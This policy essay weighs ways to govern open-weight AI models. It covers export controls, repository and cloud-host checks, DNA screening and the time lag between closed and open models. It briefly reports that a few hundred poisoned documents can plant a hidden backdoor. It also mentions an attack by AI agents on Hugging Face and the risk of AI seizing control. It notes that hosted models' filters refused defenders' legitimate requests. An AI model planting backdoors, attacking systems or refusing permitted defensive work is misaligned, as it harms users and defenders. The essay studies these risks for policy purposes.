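The leading American laboratories want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving it only to laboratories that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. A schedule would help companies that build on the models, but it could also put pressure on an evaluator who finds a problem shortly before a release is due. The institute accepts that the models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish, and that the range of capability that satisfies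 both may be narrow.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data must be done even earlier, before pretraining. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, its effects withstood fine-tuning far longer than safeguards added later, although only in small models. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses without making the model much worse at other subjects, but repairing software requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

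*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because most of the capable open-weight models now come from China. A safer American model could protect ordinary users who switch to it, but it would do little to stop attackers, who can keep using whichever model helps them most.

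### Duties on repositories

Most people who download weights get them from a repository such as Hugging Face. A repository can check who uploads a model, require an account for downloads, attach warnings and delete files. Under the European guidelines, the model's provider is the developer, not the repository, so lawmakers would need separate rules to require repositories to take these measures.

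A repository could afford to screen large numbers of models with a short automated test that detects missing refusals. The Manhattan Institute reports that Hugging Face lists 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Testing each for an hour on one rented chip at $2 an hour would cost about $300,000, though large models would need more chips. The test would also flag many models that researchers had modified for legitimate reasons, and it would not reveal what someone could teach a model with further training.

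A repository that scans files for ordinary malicious software would not detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Research by Anthropic and AISI, which the institute cites, found that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can plant one.

Deleting a model from one site leaves the copies elsewhere, so it mainly stops people who would not bother to look for another copy. Among Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% have an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. Both licences let anyone redistribute the model, so another site can legally host it unless a law forbids that.

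### Where export controls can work

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends listed goods or technology abroad or, in some cases, shares them with a foreigner at home. In January 2025, the Biden administration created one for the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that it excluded models whose weights were already public. The control was part of a wider rule that the government never enforced. A new regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally withdrew that rule in November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the withdrawal included the control on weights.

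The government had meanwhile used export law to restrict two hosted models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to National Law Review.

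The order had this effect because Anthropic still held the weights. If the company had published them, it could have stopped its own service, but users elsewhere would have kept running the model. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints".

The government's legal case for export controls may be stronger for weights than for hosted models, even though an order to a hosting company is much easier to carry out. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export, since earlier rules concerned the transfer of something like source code and treated cloud computing as a service. Sending somebody the weights looks much more like an export.

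Suppliers also keep some control over chips. The November regulation restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Officials had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

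The limit for each data centre is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 15,824 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At a third of full speed, the rate achieved in training Apertus, these chips would take about 15 months to perform 10^25 FLOP. They could repeat R1's reasoning training, which took 147,000 chip-hours, in about eight days. The rule may slow the pretraining of a new Chinese model, but it would do much less to stop a company from improving a model it can already download.

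An article in Just Security argues that controls on open weights themselves would end open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy. It also argues that the controls would do little about domestic misuse.

China may be better able to restrict future open models, because its companies publish most of the strongest ones. On 16 October it proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that 23 of them concern AI, and that the criteria for models include 10^26 FLOP of compute, two trillion parameters or a top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took far less than 10^26 FLOP, but a leaderboard criterion could cover models like them.

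The draft may not restrict publication. China's commerce ministry says the controls are limited and would not cover some access through websites and hosted services. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the government decides on the final list. A company has to register when it licenses its technology abroad, for example, but it is unclear whether publishing a model's weights under an open licence also counts as an export. If it does, the government could stop a release before anybody has a copy.

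### Whether weights are speech

An American law that required the government's permission to publish weights could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm, but the State Department refused to let him export either the source code or the paper describing it. An article in Lawfare recounts that a district court ruled that the code, like the paper, was speech. But the article argues that there is no general right to distribute model weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that convey nothing to a reader.

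Other lawyers are less sure. A second Lawfare article warns that American courts may strike down AI rules that ignore the country's strong protection of speech. Rules aimed at language models might face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A third Lawfare article argues that weights and outputs may have some constitutional protection but that legislators can still pass safety laws.

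Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks lawmakers need not wait for the courts to decide whether weights are speech. He would build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights either way. The Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965, when it required film censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a court. A regulator that had to meet similar deadlines would need its tests ready before a developer applied for a licence.

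### Checks by cloud hosts

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. Any company with enough chips can host public weights, and the Manhattan Institute lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among those that do. By April 2026, models from Chinese laboratories accounted for more than 45% of weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. A large amount of use clearly goes through hosts, though nobody can count the tokens that people generate on their own machines.

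A host can check its customers' identities, keep records, filter answers and close accounts. *Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, assesses how ready twenty such measures are. Six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that the records are true and seven restrict what the model can do. Ansari compared research papers with the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and less closely with Amazon's. When the evidence conflicted, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

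| Rating | Meaning | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying accounts, filtering answers |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs about two to three years of further work | 2 | Confirming that a model ran inside secure hardware |
| Requires research | Key parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 | A mathematical proof that a particular model gave an answer |
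| Speculative | Only an academic idea | 1 | Using the energy consumed by each request as a warning sign |

A second person independently rated seven of the measures, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and were one step apart on the other two. Their weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. It falls to 0.53 if all disagreements count equally, regardless of size, and the sample is small.

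The fifteen measures in the first row are based on commercial technology, but they might not work as regulation. Companies count tokens mainly to bill customers and limit traffic, for example. Ansari also classes the reporting of capability tests as deployable, although outsiders usually have to trust the company's own account of the results.

Ansari therefore also asked whom each measure could stop. Thirteen of the twenty measures were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a user with the resources of a state. When a state ran the hosting service itself, seventeen were inadequate and three gave partial protection, because nearly all of the measures rely on the host to keep honest records.

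Fine-tuning weakens the measures further, since it can remove any safeguard that exists only in the weights. A separate filter on the host's computers can still work, and the host can still close an account. But somebody who runs a model on private hardware has no host, and Ansari finds no shared system that anyone could use to monitor them. The remaining option is to control the chips, which would be difficult for models small enough to run on a laptop.

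Strict filters can also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, the safeguards on leading hosted models blocked its requests for help, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead. Identity checks might prevent some of these mistakes, because a host could relax its filters for a security team it had already verified.

### Stopping an attack at the point of harm

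A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA as well as instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. These checks work equally well whether the instructions came from an open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook. The one participant in Reflection AI's trial who wrote a fairly good plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus would still have needed a DNA supplier.

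Screening works best if every supplier does it, because otherwise a customer can go to one that does not. Customers can also split a sequence among several companies so that no single order looks dangerous, or buy a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory. Suppliers would need a way to compare suspicious orders, and manufacturers would have to build screening into the machines.

In cybersecurity, the equivalent measure is to repair software before attackers exploit it. Speed matters because an attacker can turn a published fix into a working attack, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's tests. If an attacker needs one day to do this, installing the fix after two days instead of ten cuts a computer's exposure from nine days to one. Automatic updates therefore protect people even if everyone has access to the model. They do not help the owners of old medical or industrial equipment whose makers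 no longer supply fixes. Those owners have to replace the equipment or disconnect it from the internet.

Criminal law applies to attackers whatever model they used. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* urges regulators and prosecutors to focus on "conduct, not code". Prosecution suits fraud and harassment, where investigators have a reasonable chance of finding the offender and punishing one can deter others. It is much weaker against hackers protected by a foreign government. A biological attack could kill thousands before anyone is prosecuted, so prevention is still necessary.

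### Using the lag to prepare

Dangerous abilities have usually appeared in closed models some months before open ones, and defenders can use that time. Evaluators find the ability in a closed model, defenders develop protection against it, and everyone at risk adopts the protection before a comparable open-weight model arrives. This works if:

time to find the ability + time to develop a defence + time to spread it < open-weight lag

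AISI put the lag in cyber abilities at four to seven months. Suppose evaluators need one month to discover that a new model can attack a common type of server, software makers need two months to release a fix, and most owners install it within another three. Most servers would then be fixed after six months, which is soon enough if the lag is seven months but two months too late if it is four.

Testing a closed model before its release gives defenders extra time. If evaluators notice an ability only after several months of public use, most of the lag has passed. Defenders may also need access to the closed model to find what it can attack. By July, access to Mythos 5 was limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review. That gave those institutions a head start but did not help hospitals abroad test their systems. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*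 (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models, partly so that defensive tools can spread widely.

A lag of a few months is too short for defences that take years, such as replacing the control systems of power stations. Either those defences have to exist before the ability appears, or developers have to postpone the release. DNA screening and automatic updates are useful partly because governments and companies can start on them now, without knowing which model will be the first dangerous one.

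Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies similar reasoning to the risk of AI systems seizing control from people. If the leading closed models were safely under control, the threat from open models would be limited, because closed models are about six months ahead. But the essay says that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, so the leading closed models may not be safely under control.

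### The benefits of open weights and the problem of irreversibility

The case for open weights is strong when a model's dangers are small. Many companies can host the same model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. In July 2026 the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter supporting open models. According to the Atlantic Council, the letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the responding founders used open models in their products.

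Users also gain privacy and independence. A hospital can analyse patients' records without sending them to another company. No developer or government can switch off a model that runs on the hospital's own computers. Anthropic's customers abroad, by contrast, lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Astral Codex Ten argues that only open weights can make an AI system truly the user's property.

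Researchers need open weights too. Muennighoff and colleagues could train s1 for a few dollars because Alibaba had published the base model, and outsiders cannot freely repeat such experiments on a closed model. Open weights also help defenders. In an account quoted by Lawfare, Hugging Face says its approach to investigating the July attack let it do in hours what usually takes days. Because the company ran the model itself, its sensitive data also stayed in-house.

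However, if a developer publishes a model at once and somebody then discovers a serious danger, no later decision can remove the copies. If the developer instead waits six months for further tests and finds nothing, the public loses six months of these benefits, but the developer can still publish the model. This is a reason for stricter tests before an open release than before a closed one, although waiting achieves less if an equally capable model is already public.

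Some opponents of a ban still think safety rules should apply to open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks some supporters of open models want an impossible law, one that deals with catastrophic risks but never prevents anyone from publishing a model.

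Careful behaviour by most developers is not enough, because a single dangerous release makes its capabilities available to everyone. Suppose ten laboratories each publish a model, and each independently has a 5% chance of overlooking a serious danger. The chance that at least one dangerous model becomes public is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If better tests reduced each laboratory's chance to 1%, the combined chance would still be almost 10%.
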